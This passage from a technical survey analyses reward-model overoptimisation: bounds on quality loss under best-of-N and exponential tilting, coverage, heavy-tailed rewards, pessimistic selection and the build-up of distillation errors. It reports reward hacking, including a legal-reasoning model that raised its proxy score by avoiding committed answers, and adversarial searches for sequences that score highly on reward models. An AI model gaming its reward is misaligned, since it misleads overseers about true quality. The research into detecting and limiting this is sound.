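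Gui and colleagues provide the most useful recent evidence on how often true quality falls, using checkable correctness as the true reward. They used 13 trained reward models to rank responses from a public dataset, which has 32 responses per prompt on five tasks: mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code. The highest-scoring eighth of responses was less accurate than average in only six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, all on the coding task.

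Only one of the 65 showed a statistically supported rise and fall. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and fell 6 percentage points by N = 32. Three others on the coding task made results worse from the first selection, with losses of 8 to 17 points. One of these was Nemotron-340B, by far the largest of the four, so size alone did not prevent the problem.

In a longer test, four reward models ranked 256 answers per problem on two mathematics benchmarks. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, accuracy did not clearly fall as N grew for any combination of model and benchmark. When Tulu-3 8B received only the answers, accuracy on the harder benchmark peaked at N = 4 and fell 6 points by N = 256. Hiding the question but keeping the usual chat format reduced this loss to a statistically insignificant 0.8 points, so the unusual format may have caused the drop.

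These results are reassuring for light selection, but 32 samples correspond to only five rounds of repeated best-of-2. A flaw in the top 0.1 per cent of scores could change accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points at N = 32, but a few rounds later most selected outputs would come from that top 0.1 per cent. The samples also come from fixed models, whereas training can lead a policy to produce outputs that no stored pool contains.

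*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a training run of this kind on a legal-reasoning model. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The model had learned to score well by not committing to an answer, and accuracy eventually fell on all 16 tasks. The three early checkpoints show no initial improvement in accuracy, although they could have missed an earlier peak.

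The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007 nats. If this were the divergence over whole replies, accuracy could have changed by at most 6 percentage points from its starting value, because Pinsker's inequality bounds the change in any event's probability by √(KL/2). The log therefore probably records an average per token, and a developer who read it as the divergence over whole replies would think the model had hardly changed.

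## How reward-model errors limit the safe amount of tilt

Finding the exact turning point requires knowing the true reward of outputs that the starting model almost never produces. Developers rarely know this, but they may know roughly how large the reward model's errors are. They can then use standard inequalities to bound how much a given tilt can reduce quality. The bound depends heavily on how often large errors occur.

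### Splitting the loss

Write ε(y) = r(y) − V(y) for the reward model's error on a reply, so that a positive ε means an overrated reply. For any comparator policy π\*, substituting V = r − ε gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[V]=\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r]\big)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\varepsilon]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\varepsilon]$$

The loss in true reward is the proxy gap, plus the reward model's average error on the tilted model's outputs, minus its average error on the comparator's outputs. The proxy gap is at most D/λ, where D is the comparator's KL divergence from π_0. The error on the comparator's outputs does not depend on λ. By the covariance identity with ε in place of V, the average error on the tilted model's outputs changes with λ at the rate Cov_λ(ε, r). Increasing λ therefore raises this error whenever higher-scoring outputs tend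 to be more overrated.

In the three-output example from the previous section, the errors on A, B and C are 0, 0 and 3. The comparator is the policy that always answers B. At λ = 6, the tilted model scores 0.80 higher than the comparator on the proxy, but its average error is 2.40, so its true reward is 1.60 lower.

### Two bounds on the error

Let w(y) = π_λ(y)/π_0(y) be the factor by which tilting has changed a reply's probability. The average error under π_λ is E_{π_0}[wε], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

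$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\varepsilon]\big|\le\bar\varepsilon\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi_\lambda\|\pi_0)},\qquad \bar\varepsilon=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\varepsilon^2]}$$

Here ε̄ is the root-mean-square error on the starting model's outputs, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (w − 1)² under π_0. Several of the papers below define χ² with an extra factor of 1/2. In the three-output example, ε̄ is 0.095. At the turning point the square root is 3.7, so the bound is 0.35, and the actual average error is 0.30. At λ = 6 the square root is 25, and the bound and the actual error are both 2.40. The bound is tight because all the error is on a single output.

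The other bound assumes that ε is σ-sub-Gaussian under π_0, meaning that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{t(\varepsilon-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\varepsilon])}\big]\le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}\quad\text{for every }t$$

Roughly, large errors are no more common than under a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The algebra that located the exponential tilt showed that no policy's expected reward, minus 1/η times its KL divergence, exceeds (1/η) log Z. Applying this to ε, with t in place of η, gives

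$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\varepsilon]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\varepsilon]\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

With the best choice of t, the right-hand side is σ√(2 KL). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves an inequality of this √KL form for the proxy reward, then extends it to the true reward by subtracting a term for how much the proxy overestimates the true reward.

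Which bound is tighter depends on the problem. For a Gaussian proxy with standard deviation s, 1 + χ² equals exp(λ²s²) and √(2 KL) equals λs. At λs = 5, the root-mean-square bound multiplies ε̄ by about 270,000, while the sub-Gaussian bound multiplies σ by 5. In the three-output example, the root-mean-square bound is tighter. One output in a thousand has an error of 3, so the smallest valid σ is 0.81, more than eight times ε̄. At the turning point, the sub-Gaussian bound is 1.24 and the root-mean-square bound is 0.35.

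### Coverage

Theorists call 1 + χ² the coverage coefficient of a policy, written C. It equals the average of π(y)/π_0(y) over the policy's own outputs, and it is large when the policy often produces outputs that are rare under π_0.

A low average error on π_0 is weak evidence of a low error on π_λ, because π_λ can favor outputs that π_0 rarely produces. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on a set of outputs with probability 1/C under π_0, where it is wrong by ε̄√C. Its root-mean-square error under π_0 is ε̄, and samples from π_0 fall in this set only once in C draws on average. A policy that produces only outputs in this set has coverage coefficient C, and the reward model is wrong by ε̄√C on every output.

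The two kinds of tilt differ greatly in coverage. Best-of-N has C = N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, since it never multiplies a reply's probability by more than N. After ten exact rounds of best-of-2, C is about 512. An exponential tilt of a Gaussian reward with the same KL divergence, 5.9 nats, has a C of about 140,000, so its worst-case error for a given ε̄ is about 16 times larger. This supports the conjecture of Sessa and colleagues that best-of-N is harder to hack. It also shows that tilts with equal KL divergence can differ in their exposure to reward-model errors.

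Some of this exposure is unavoidable. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study algorithms that can sample from π_0 and query a reward model with root-mean-square error ε̄. They prove that for every such algorithm there is a problem on which it falls short of some comparator with coverage at most C by at least

$$\tfrac14\,\bar\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$$

A comparator that keeps the best 1/148 of the starting outputs (D = 5) has C = 148, so the shortfall can be three times ε̄ no matter how much computation the algorithm uses. This is a worst case, and a particular reward model may do much better.

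In the real comparisons of Gui and colleagues, average accuracy was quite informative. Across their 65 combinations of task and reward model, ordinary pairwise ranking accuracy predicted where using fewer than 32 samples would help, with an area under the curve of 0.97. (This is the probability of ranking a case that would benefit above one that wouldn't, so 0.5 is chance.) Measuring quality among the top scores directly was only slightly better, at 0.98. But at N = 32 the coverage coefficient is only about 16, far below what long training runs reach.

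### Balancing the proxy gap against the error

With a Gaussian proxy of standard deviation s and σ-sub-Gaussian errors, the pieces combine into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[V]\le\frac D\lambda+\sigma s\lambda+\sigma\sqrt{2D}$$

The last term bounds the comparator's own error. The two terms that depend on λ are equal, and their sum is smallest, at

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{D}{\sigma s}}$$

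For D = 5, s = 1 and σ = 0.2, the recommended tilt is λ = 5, which a developer would reach after 25 rounds at η = 0.2. Each of the two terms is 1 and the comparator's error adds at most 0.63, so the tilted model's true reward is at most 2.63 below the comparator's. The recommended tilt is finite and shrinks as the errors grow, whereas under the regret bounds, which don't account for error, it grows without limit.

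This bound is derived from standard inequalities, has not been tested by experiment, and is very loose. At λ = 5 the proxy reward has risen by λs² = 5, while a comparator within 5 nats of π_0 can have gained at most √10 ≈ 3.16. The comparator has therefore gained at least 1.84 less proxy reward than the tilted model, although the bound allows it to have gained up to 1 more. The true reward has risen by at least 5 − 1 = 4 for the tilted model and by at most 3.79 for the comparator. The tilted model is therefore better than every comparator the bound covers, although the bound allows it to be 2.63 worse. Under these assumptions the true gain is at least λs(s − σ) at every λ, so the true reward never falls below its starting value if σ is smaller than s. The bound is smallest at λ = 5, but this is not a turning point in the true reward.

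Those reassuring numbers depend on assumptions that are hard to check. At λ = 5, a typical output scores five standard deviations above the starting mean. Fewer than one in three million starting outputs score that high, so an ordinary test set can't show that the proxy is still Gaussian there or that σ is still 0.2.

The formula is also unreliable as a rough estimate of the turning point. For the three-output example, with B as the comparator, it gives λ = 3.1, close to the true value of 2.84. When output C is a thousand times rarer, it gives 3.7, but the true value is 6.5.

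Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, prove a closely related trade-off. They add random noise to the scores before choosing the best sample, in order to protect the people whose preferences trained the reward model, and with many samples this is equivalent to an exponential tilt. For Gaussian errors, their bound is, up to constants,

$$\frac C\lambda+\lambda\bar\varepsilon^2+\bar\varepsilon\sqrt C$$

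plus a term that vanishes as the number of samples grows. The error term λε̄² is what tilting adds when a Gaussian error is independent of V. In the example above it would be 0.2 instead of 1, because σsλ allows for an error perfectly correlated with the proxy. The best tilt is λ = √C/ε̄, where the bound matches the floor of Huang, Block and colleagues up to a constant. With C = 2 and ε̄ = 0.35, values that Jain and colleagues use as an illustration, it is about 4.

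### How often large errors occur

What we can infer about a reply from an extreme score depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Gui and colleagues classify the possibilities, assuming that the true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it.

A reply can reach an extreme score by having a high true reward or a large error. A reply whose true reward is higher by Δ needs an error smaller by Δ to reach the same score. If the density of large errors t falls off like exp(−κt), the smaller error is exp(κΔ) times more likely. Among replies with extreme scores, the true reward V therefore follows its starting distribution tilted by exp(κV). Gaussian tails fall off faster than any exponential, so κ is effectively infinite. A Laplace error, with density proportional to exp(−|ε|/b), has κ = 1/b. For heavier tails, such as those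 of Student's t-distribution, κ is zero and an extreme score gives no information about true reward.

The last column of this table applies the results to a task where half of the starting model's replies are correct, with V = 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one.

| Reward-model error | True quality of best-of-N as N grows | Share correct in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, independent of V | never falls, approaches the best possible | 100% |
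| Laplace with b = 1, independent of V | never falls, levels off at a plateau | 73% |
| Student's t, independent of V | returns to the starting mean | 50% |
| Gaussian, larger on wrong replies | can fall below the starting mean | 0% |

As before, an exponential tilt with independent errors reweights V by exp(λV), provided that Z(λ) is finite. With Laplace errors, Z(λ) is finite only when λ is below 1/b, so the tilt has the same plateau as best-of-N. With Student's t errors, Z(λ) is infinite for every positive λ, so the exact tilt doesn't exist, and a large tilt of a finite sample picks the reply with the largest error.

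In the table's last row, the errors are Gaussian but their spread depends on V. As the tilt grows, quality approaches that of the outputs with the noisiest scores. Suppose correct replies have scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong replies have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The reward model scores a correct reply higher than a wrong one 71 per cent of the time. An exponential tilt multiplies the odds of a wrong reply by exp(0.625λ² − λ). The share of correct replies rises from 50 to 60 per cent at λ = 0.8, then falls to 50 per cent at λ = 1.6 and 7 per cent at λ = 3. The advantage of correct replies grows in proportion to λ, but the effect of the extra noise grows in proportion to λ², so the noise eventually outweighs the advantage, however small the difference in spread.

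Gui and colleagues checked the classification by simulation, with N up to 512 and 20,000 sets of candidates per setting. Quality did not decline with Gaussian or Laplace errors at any of six levels of correlation between score and quality. It declined at all six with heavy-tailed Student's t errors with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality rose throughout; by the theorem it must eventually return to the mean, but so slowly that this happens far beyond N = 512. When errors were larger on bad outputs, quality fell in four of six settings, by up to 1.9 standard deviations of the true reward, and ended below that of a random choice. The proxy's pairwise accuracy was 83 per cent in one of the settings where quality fell.

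The six real failures on the coding task appear to fit the table's last row. Errors that are independent of correctness, however heavy their tails, cannot make top-scoring programs less accurate than average, because a correct program is still at least as likely as a wrong one to pass any score threshold. So unless the failures were sampling noise, these reward models' errors must have favoured wrong programs. The spread of the top scores can be measured without labels, but it did not identify the failures (area under the curve 0.36).

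### What a KL penalty cannot prevent

Limiting the KL divergence from π_0, the usual safeguard, can also fail when the proxy reward has heavy tails under π_0, meaning that the probability of the reward exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policy then achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from π_0.

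The proof constructs such a policy by slightly raising the share of outputs that score above t. Suppose that the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. Raising the share of outputs that score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds 15 to the average proxy reward, or 17 standard deviations, and adds 0.15 nats to the KL divergence. Raising the share that score above a million to one in 100,000 adds the same 15 to the average but only 0.0003 nats to the KL divergence. As t rises, the extra reward per added output grows faster than the KL divergence per added output, which grows only with the logarithm of the output's rarity.

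In both cases, at least 99 per cent of outputs still come from the starting model. Kwa and colleagues show that if the true reward has light tails, it can hardly rise or fall at such a small KL divergence. The "catastrophe" is therefore a huge proxy score with no real improvement, and a KL penalty can't ensure that the model's reward gains are genuine. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Whether training finds one depends on its dynamics, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together.

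If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward V, weakening the penalty raises the true reward, without limit if V has no upper bound. Independence is essential. In one counterexample, V is a standard Gaussian, and the reward model is exactly right except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every value of V, but selecting for ever higher scores still brings the expected true reward back to 0, its starting value, because mediocre outputs have the noisiest scores.

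Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked approximately Gaussian on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, but on random tokens it was unclear whether the tail was heavy. They also used an adversarial method to search for high-scoring token sequences. Using the best one for 1 per cent of outputs would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats but raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They conclude that dependence between error and quality, rather than heavy tails, probably explains the declines that Gao and colleagues measured.

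The reward tails measured on ordinary outputs can change once an optimiser searches for weaknesses in the reward model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes experiments with an attack that searches directly over tokens. Under a KL penalty, the attack produced heavier-tailed rewards, and the gold reward rose and then fell as the divergence increased. With a Rényi penalty of order 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and levelled off. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²), the logarithm of the coverage coefficient.

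### What reward errors cost best-of-N

For best-of-N with rewards between 0 and R, Huang, Block and colleagues bound the loss against a comparator with coverage C by a constant times

$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\bar\varepsilon)}{N}+\bar\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

once N is somewhat larger than C. The first term falls as N grows because the samples are likelier to include a reply as good as the comparator's. The second is the root-mean-square bound again, with C ≈ N/2 for the best-of-N policy itself. Exact repetition of best-of-2 doubles N each round, so each round multiplies this term by √2.

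With R = 1, C = 10 and ε̄ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the bound is smallest at N ≈ 440, where it is 0.31, compared with a floor of 0.03. In general, the best N leaves a loss proportional to ε̄^(2/3), while the floor is proportional to ε̄. A matching lower bound shows that no choice of N does better on every problem. In best-of-N, N controls both how many good replies the search can find and how far it reaches into the region where the reward model is unreliable. Best-of-N still nearly matches the floor when the comparator multiplies no reply's probability by more than a modest factor.

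*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays finite as N grows but can be too loose to show that large N is safe. The bound replaces ε̄ with the largest error on any reply, divided by the square root of the probability of the top-scoring replies. If that probability is one in a million, the largest error is multiplied by 1,000. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is then informative only if the largest error is below 0.001.

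The bound for soft best-of-N includes a smaller measure of error and an extra term that falls as 1/η, so an intermediate η can have a better guarantee than always choosing the response with the top score. In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model and prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, another language model judged the true reward. Harmlessness improved with N when the reward model was strong, but declined at large N when it was weak. Softer selection reduced this decline, which was small to begin with, since the scores with the weak model all stayed between about 0.48 and 0.52.

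### Pessimistic selection

If χ² measures how far errors can grow, a developer can penalise it directly. Replace the KL penalty by one of strength β on the chi-squared divergence from π_0, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\frac\beta2\,\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)$$

The best policy is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\max\!\Big\{0,\frac{r(y)-c}{\beta}\Big\}$$

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, it never exceeds 11, whereas a KL penalty of the same strength allows multipliers of up to e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this makes the KL penalty too weak to stop a policy from exploiting reward errors. In the heavy-tailed example above, the policy that costs 0.15 nats has a χ² of about 100,000, and the one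 that costs 0.0003 nats has a χ² of about 100 million.

Theorists call this approach pessimism, because it amounts to maximising a lower bound on the true reward. By the root-mean-square bound, a policy with coverage C_π has a true reward of at least E_π[r] − ε̄√C_π. Since ε̄√C_π is at most βC_π/2 + ε̄²/(2β), the penalised objective equals a lower bound on the true reward, up to a constant. Comparing its maximiser with a comparator of coverage C gives

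$$\text{loss}\le\bar\varepsilon\sqrt C+\frac{\beta C}{2}+\frac{\bar\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

At β = ε̄/√C, this is 2ε̄√C, eight times the floor. The guarantee depends only on the comparator's coverage, not on the coverage of every policy that training might reach. Choosing the ideal β still requires knowing ε̄ and C.

The three-output example shows how much the choice of penalty can matter. The χ²-penalised policy reaches a true reward of 0.96 at β = 0.101, compared with peaks of 0.485 for the exponential tilt and 0.91 for best-of-N. It beats the exponential tilt's best result for every β between about 0.004 and 0.22. It does well because C, which scores 2, gets only twice B's multiplier at β = 0.101. If β is too small, the policy still produces almost only C.

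Huang, Block and colleagues apply this policy when the model answers a query, without retraining it. Their algorithm estimates c from N samples, then goes through the samples, accepting each with probability proportional to its multiplier, until it accepts one. This takes on the order of R/β samples, and using more never weakens the guarantee. They compared this pessimistic method with best-of-8,192 on answers from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. With a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6 per cent relative to the starting model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the strongest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and the pessimistic method by 12.4 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

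The comparison favours pessimism somewhat, since they tuned β but fixed N at a large value. They also expected pessimism to have little advantage on tasks with right or wrong answers, because the ideal policy there multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, and a well-chosen N already works well in that case.

For training, Huang, Zhan and colleagues change one line of direct preference optimisation. They replace the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability and the reference's with the ratio plus its logarithm, which penalises the χ² and KL divergences together. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, use the ratio-matching method of the first section, but optimise the worst case over a family of plausible reward models. This performed about as well as standard methods when the preference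 data were unbiased and significantly better when they were biased.

Penalizing the whole distribution discourages every departure from π_0, including departures toward better replies. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative and instead subtract a penalty from the score of each unfamiliar reply. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary replies, and treat a reply as unfamiliar when the prediction is poor. They trained the network only on school mathematics (GSM8K), then tested it on GSM8K, harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives accuracy in per cent at N = 512.

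| How the method picks a reply | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Highest reward minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Smallest penalty, ignoring reward | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty clearly helped on all three tasks. But on the two outside its training data, choosing the most familiar reply and ignoring the reward model worked best. On GSM8K, that method came within a point of combining familiarity with the reward. Much of the improvement therefore came from relying less on a poor reward model, and the results give little evidence of how much the penalty would help with a good one.

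## Step size and the errors made in distillation

With exact updates and a fixed reward model, the result depends only on the cumulative tilt λ = ηT. Halving the step size therefore doubles the number of rounds before true quality starts to fall, but quality still peaks at the same λ and the same level.

Smaller steps do give developers more models to choose from. In the three-output example, where true reward peaks at 0.485, steps of 0.5 reach 0.48 at round 6. Steps of 2 reach only 0.40 at round 1 and fall to 0.26 at round 2. Very fine steps add little, because true reward is nearly flat around its peak. Stopping 0.25 away from the turning point lowers true reward by about 0.01.

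Training only approximates each tilt, so one large step and many small ones produce different models. A large step leaves few useful samples for fitting the model, while many small steps let errors accumulate over more rounds.

### Effective sample size

The weighted fit draws n replies from the current model π_t and weights each by w = exp(ηr). If a few replies carry most of the weight, the batch is only as informative as a much smaller number of equally weighted replies. The usual estimate of that number is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². As a share of n, for large n, it is

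$$\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e^{\eta r}]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e^{2\eta r}]}=\frac{1}{1+\chi^2(q_t\,\|\,\pi_t)}$$

The effective share is the reciprocal of the coverage coefficient from the previous section, measured from π_t instead of π_0. For a Gaussian reward with standard deviation s, it is exp(−η²s²). With s = 1, a tilt of 4 in one step leaves an effective share of about one sample in ten million. Eight steps of 0.5 add up to the same tilt, and the effective share at each step is 78 per cent. *Discrete Tilt Matching* (2026), which fine-tunes models that generate by filling in masked tokens, takes small steps because reweighting all at once gives high-variance weights and causes the model to collapse onto a few kinds of output.

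But every extra round refits the model to a new finite sample, which adds noise of its own. Suppose that a fit's squared error is inversely proportional to its effective number of samples, that errors in different rounds are independent, and that the developer can afford a fixed number of samples for the whole run. The total squared error is then proportional to T² exp(λ²s²/T²), which is smallest at T = λs. That corresponds to a step of one standard deviation of the reward. For λs = 4:

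| Rounds | Step (ηs) | Effective share per round | Total squared error (best = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.00001% | 200,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 37% | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 78% | 1.9 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 99% | 37 |

The calculation is rough, but it explains why tiny steps can hurt. A weighted fit learns the whole distribution from samples in every round, so its noise doesn't disappear as η goes to zero, even though the target then approaches the current model.

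Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo (2025) avoid most of this noise in *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning*. They work with generators that turn random noise into an image by following a learned velocity field. Their training target is the current model's prediction plus a reward-dependent correction, so sampling noise enters mainly through the correction. They prove that, for small enough steps, the gradient of this loss has the same average as the gradient of the weighted fit and varies no more. The noise from the correction shrinks roughly in proportion to η, which removes most of the penalty in the table's last row. Ratio matching has a similar advantage, because the target for each pair of replies is η times their difference in score, which is known exactly.

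### How errors add up

Let δ_t(y) be the error that round t makes in the log-probability of reply y. Ignoring normalising constants,

$$\log\pi_{t+1}=\log\pi_t+\eta r+\delta_t,\qquad \pi_T\propto\pi_0\exp\Big(\lambda r+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\delta_t\Big)$$

Each round starts from the model the previous one produced, so distillation errors carry over and add up. A bias of 0.02 nats towards one reply over another, repeated for 100 rounds, becomes 2 nats and multiplies the odds of the favoured reply over the other by 7.4. Independent errors of the same size grow only with the square root of the number of rounds, to about 0.2 nats, which changes the odds by about a fifth.

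The formula also shows that fitting errors act like reward errors. The final model is an exact tilt toward r + δ̄/η, where δ̄ is the average fitting error per round and η is the step size. A bias of 0.02 nats per round is equivalent to a reward error of 0.04 with steps of 0.5, and 0.4 with steps of 0.05. The bounds from the previous section apply to the combined error.

Whether smaller steps help therefore depends on how quickly the error per round shrinks with η. The table assumes a fixed λ and a fixed number of samples per round.

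| Source of error | Size per round | Total over λ/η rounds | Effect of halving η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias in the fit | constant | λ/η | doubles |
| Sampling noise in a weighted fit | roughly constant | √(λ/η) | rises 41% |
| Fresh noise in the scores | η | √(λη) | falls 29% |
| First-order approximation of the tilt | η² | λη | halves |

*Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues, 2025) relies on the last row of the table. The method splits one large tilt of a diffusion model, of the kind used to generate images, into N equal parts and replaces each small exponential with its first-order approximation. Each part has an error of order 1/N², so the total error is of order 1/N. The method needs only reward scores, not the reward's gradients.

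Their experiment doesn't show the predicted improvement. They tilted a mixture of two Gaussians in the plane, for which the exact answer is known. The negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 6.48 with 20 steps, 6.94 with 50, 7.23 with 100 and 6.34 with 200, while the running time rose from 63 seconds with 20 steps to 645 with 200.

These scores are also strangely poor. A perfect fit would score about 2.8, and the unchanged starting model would score about 6.8. Pachebat and colleagues report that the method recovered the target, so they may have mistakenly compared the finished model with the starting distribution, which would also give about 6.8. Either way, the scores don't show how many steps are best, and the paper leaves that choice open.

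Potaptchik and colleagues discuss approximation error, which an exact version of their update removes, and error from incomplete training, which they say compounds over successive updates. Some idea of the training error comes from a physics test in which they trained a model to sample the positions of 13 interacting particles, using 1,000 steps of size 0.001 with 800 gradient updates each. Weighting the finished model's samples to match the exact target gave an effective sample size of 51 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the best earlier method with a reported figure.

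If the logarithms of those weights are roughly Gaussian, 51 per cent corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.82 nats in the accumulated error. Over 1,000 rounds, a constant bias of 0.0008 nats per round would produce that much, as would independent errors of 0.026 nats per round. A run of that length therefore needs very accurate fits, which a language model trained for a few hundred gradient updates per round may not achieve.

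Small steps can also make the training signal hard to measure. Zhu and colleagues, who use ratio matching, found training unstable when the moving reference came too close to the current model. They draw samples from a third copy of the model to keep the ratios informative.

### Which errors cancel

As with changing rewards, scoring errors that differ between rounds partly cancel. If a judge adds independent noise to its scores in each round, the average noise over T rounds shrinks as 1/√T. With the same total tilt, 16 rounds therefore reduce the effect of the noise to a quarter of what it would be in a single round.

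*StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to Vieillard and colleagues' 2020 work on value iteration, a standard algorithm for sequential decisions. A KL penalty toward the previous policy makes each new policy depend on an average of past value estimates. The error bound then depends on the size of the averaged error, which can be much smaller than the average size of the individual errors. Without the penalty, the policy depends only on the latest estimate and is exposed to its full error. *StaQ* extends the analysis to policy iteration, which re-evaluates each new policy.

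Averaging doesn't reduce the errors of a frozen reward model, which are the same in every round, or fitting errors that recur. Davey and colleagues note that imperfect policy updates add a lower limit on the final error, separate from the one caused by imperfect evaluation. *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization* (2023) likewise finds that fitting errors directly determine the level at which convergence stalls.

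Davey and colleagues avoid update errors by storing the last M value estimates and computing the policy from their weighted sum instead of fitting it. In small arcade-style games, increasing M improved performance up to a point, after which performance was close to that of the exact method. This works when the policy chooses among a short list of actions, but not for whole texts, where distillation is used because the normalised policy is too hard to compute directly.

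A related lemma in *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent* (2023) limits how far the true value can fall in one round. If evaluations are wrong by at most τ everywhere, the fall is at most 2τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 2τ when a whole reply counts as one action. With exact updates and a fixed reward model, the total fall over the entire run is also at most 2τ, because the average proxy reward never falls and differs from the average true reward by at most τ at both the start and the end. If the errors change between rounds, the falls can add up.

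A penalty toward a fixed distribution makes old errors fade. *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that convergence under a fixed regulariser remains fast and stable when evaluations and updates are imperfect. With an anchor of strength β toward π_0, as in WIND, each round divides earlier errors by 1 + βη. If every round adds the same bias, the total levels off at (1 + βη)/(βη) times that bias. For β = η = 0.1, this is 101 times, so a weak anchor still lets a lot of bias accumulate.

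Another way to stop errors accumulating is to aim at the full tilt of π_0 in every round, which is the lazy form of mirror descent. Schlisselberg, Sherman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Approximation in Online Mirror Descent* that inexact solutions have only a minor effect in the lazy form, because each round solves its problem afresh. A distillation version could use ratio matching with π_0 as the reference and λ(r − r̄) as the target, while drawing samples from the latest model. Each fit would then correct earlier mistakes on the sampled replies.

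### Outputs that cannot come back

A rare output can have almost no effect on the training objective. By the identity in the first section, the reverse KL divergence from the fitted model to its target is exactly η times the shortfall in the round's objective J. Suppose a reply has probability one in a million and scores 1 higher than every other reply, so that at η = 1 it should become e times likelier. Leaving its probability unchanged adds about 0.7 millionths of a nat to the divergence. If the fit tolerates errors of a millionth of a nat, the reply's probability can stay unchanged in every round, although exact updates would raise it to about half after 14 rounds.

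Schlisselberg and colleagues prove a version of this for changing rewards. If the error allowed in each update is at least 4η exp(−ηT/3), multiplicative weights has regret proportional to T on some reward sequences, so its average regret never vanishes. At the step sizes recommended earlier, this threshold is about two billionths of a nat for 100 rounds and about 10⁻³⁷ nats for 1,600. In their construction, an output's probability becomes so small that the allowed error lets the algorithm leave it there even when the rewards favour it. This is a worst-case result, and real training errors may be less harmful.

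The requirement is milder when rewards are fixed or drawn independently from one distribution. Errors of order 1/(d²T⁴) are then small enough if the model can represent every distribution over the d options. This is still very strict when d is the number of possible texts. The milder requirement is also not enough for some restricted sets of distributions, and a neural network can represent only a restricted set. Other penalties, such as the log-barrier, allow larger errors because they keep probabilities further from zero, but they produce a different update from the exponential tilt.

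Sampling can remove outputs altogether. A reply with probability p is missing from n samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 37 per cent for p = 0.001 and n = 1,000. If the fitted model reproduces its samples exactly, it gives a missing reply probability zero, and no later reweighting can restore it. In the three-output example, the output most likely to disappear is C, the bad one that the reward model overrates. Its removal would prevent overoptimisation, but sampling can remove a rare good reply in the same way.

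Diversity falls this way even when η = 0. If the fit reproduces n samples exactly, the chance that two random outputs differ shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n each round. With 16 samples per prompt, this chance would fall by 72 per cent in 20 rounds. Networks share what they learn across prompts and rarely memorise a batch, so the real loss should be slower. They also don't assign probabilities of exactly zero, but a reply with probability 10⁻¹² will almost never appear in a sample of practical size.

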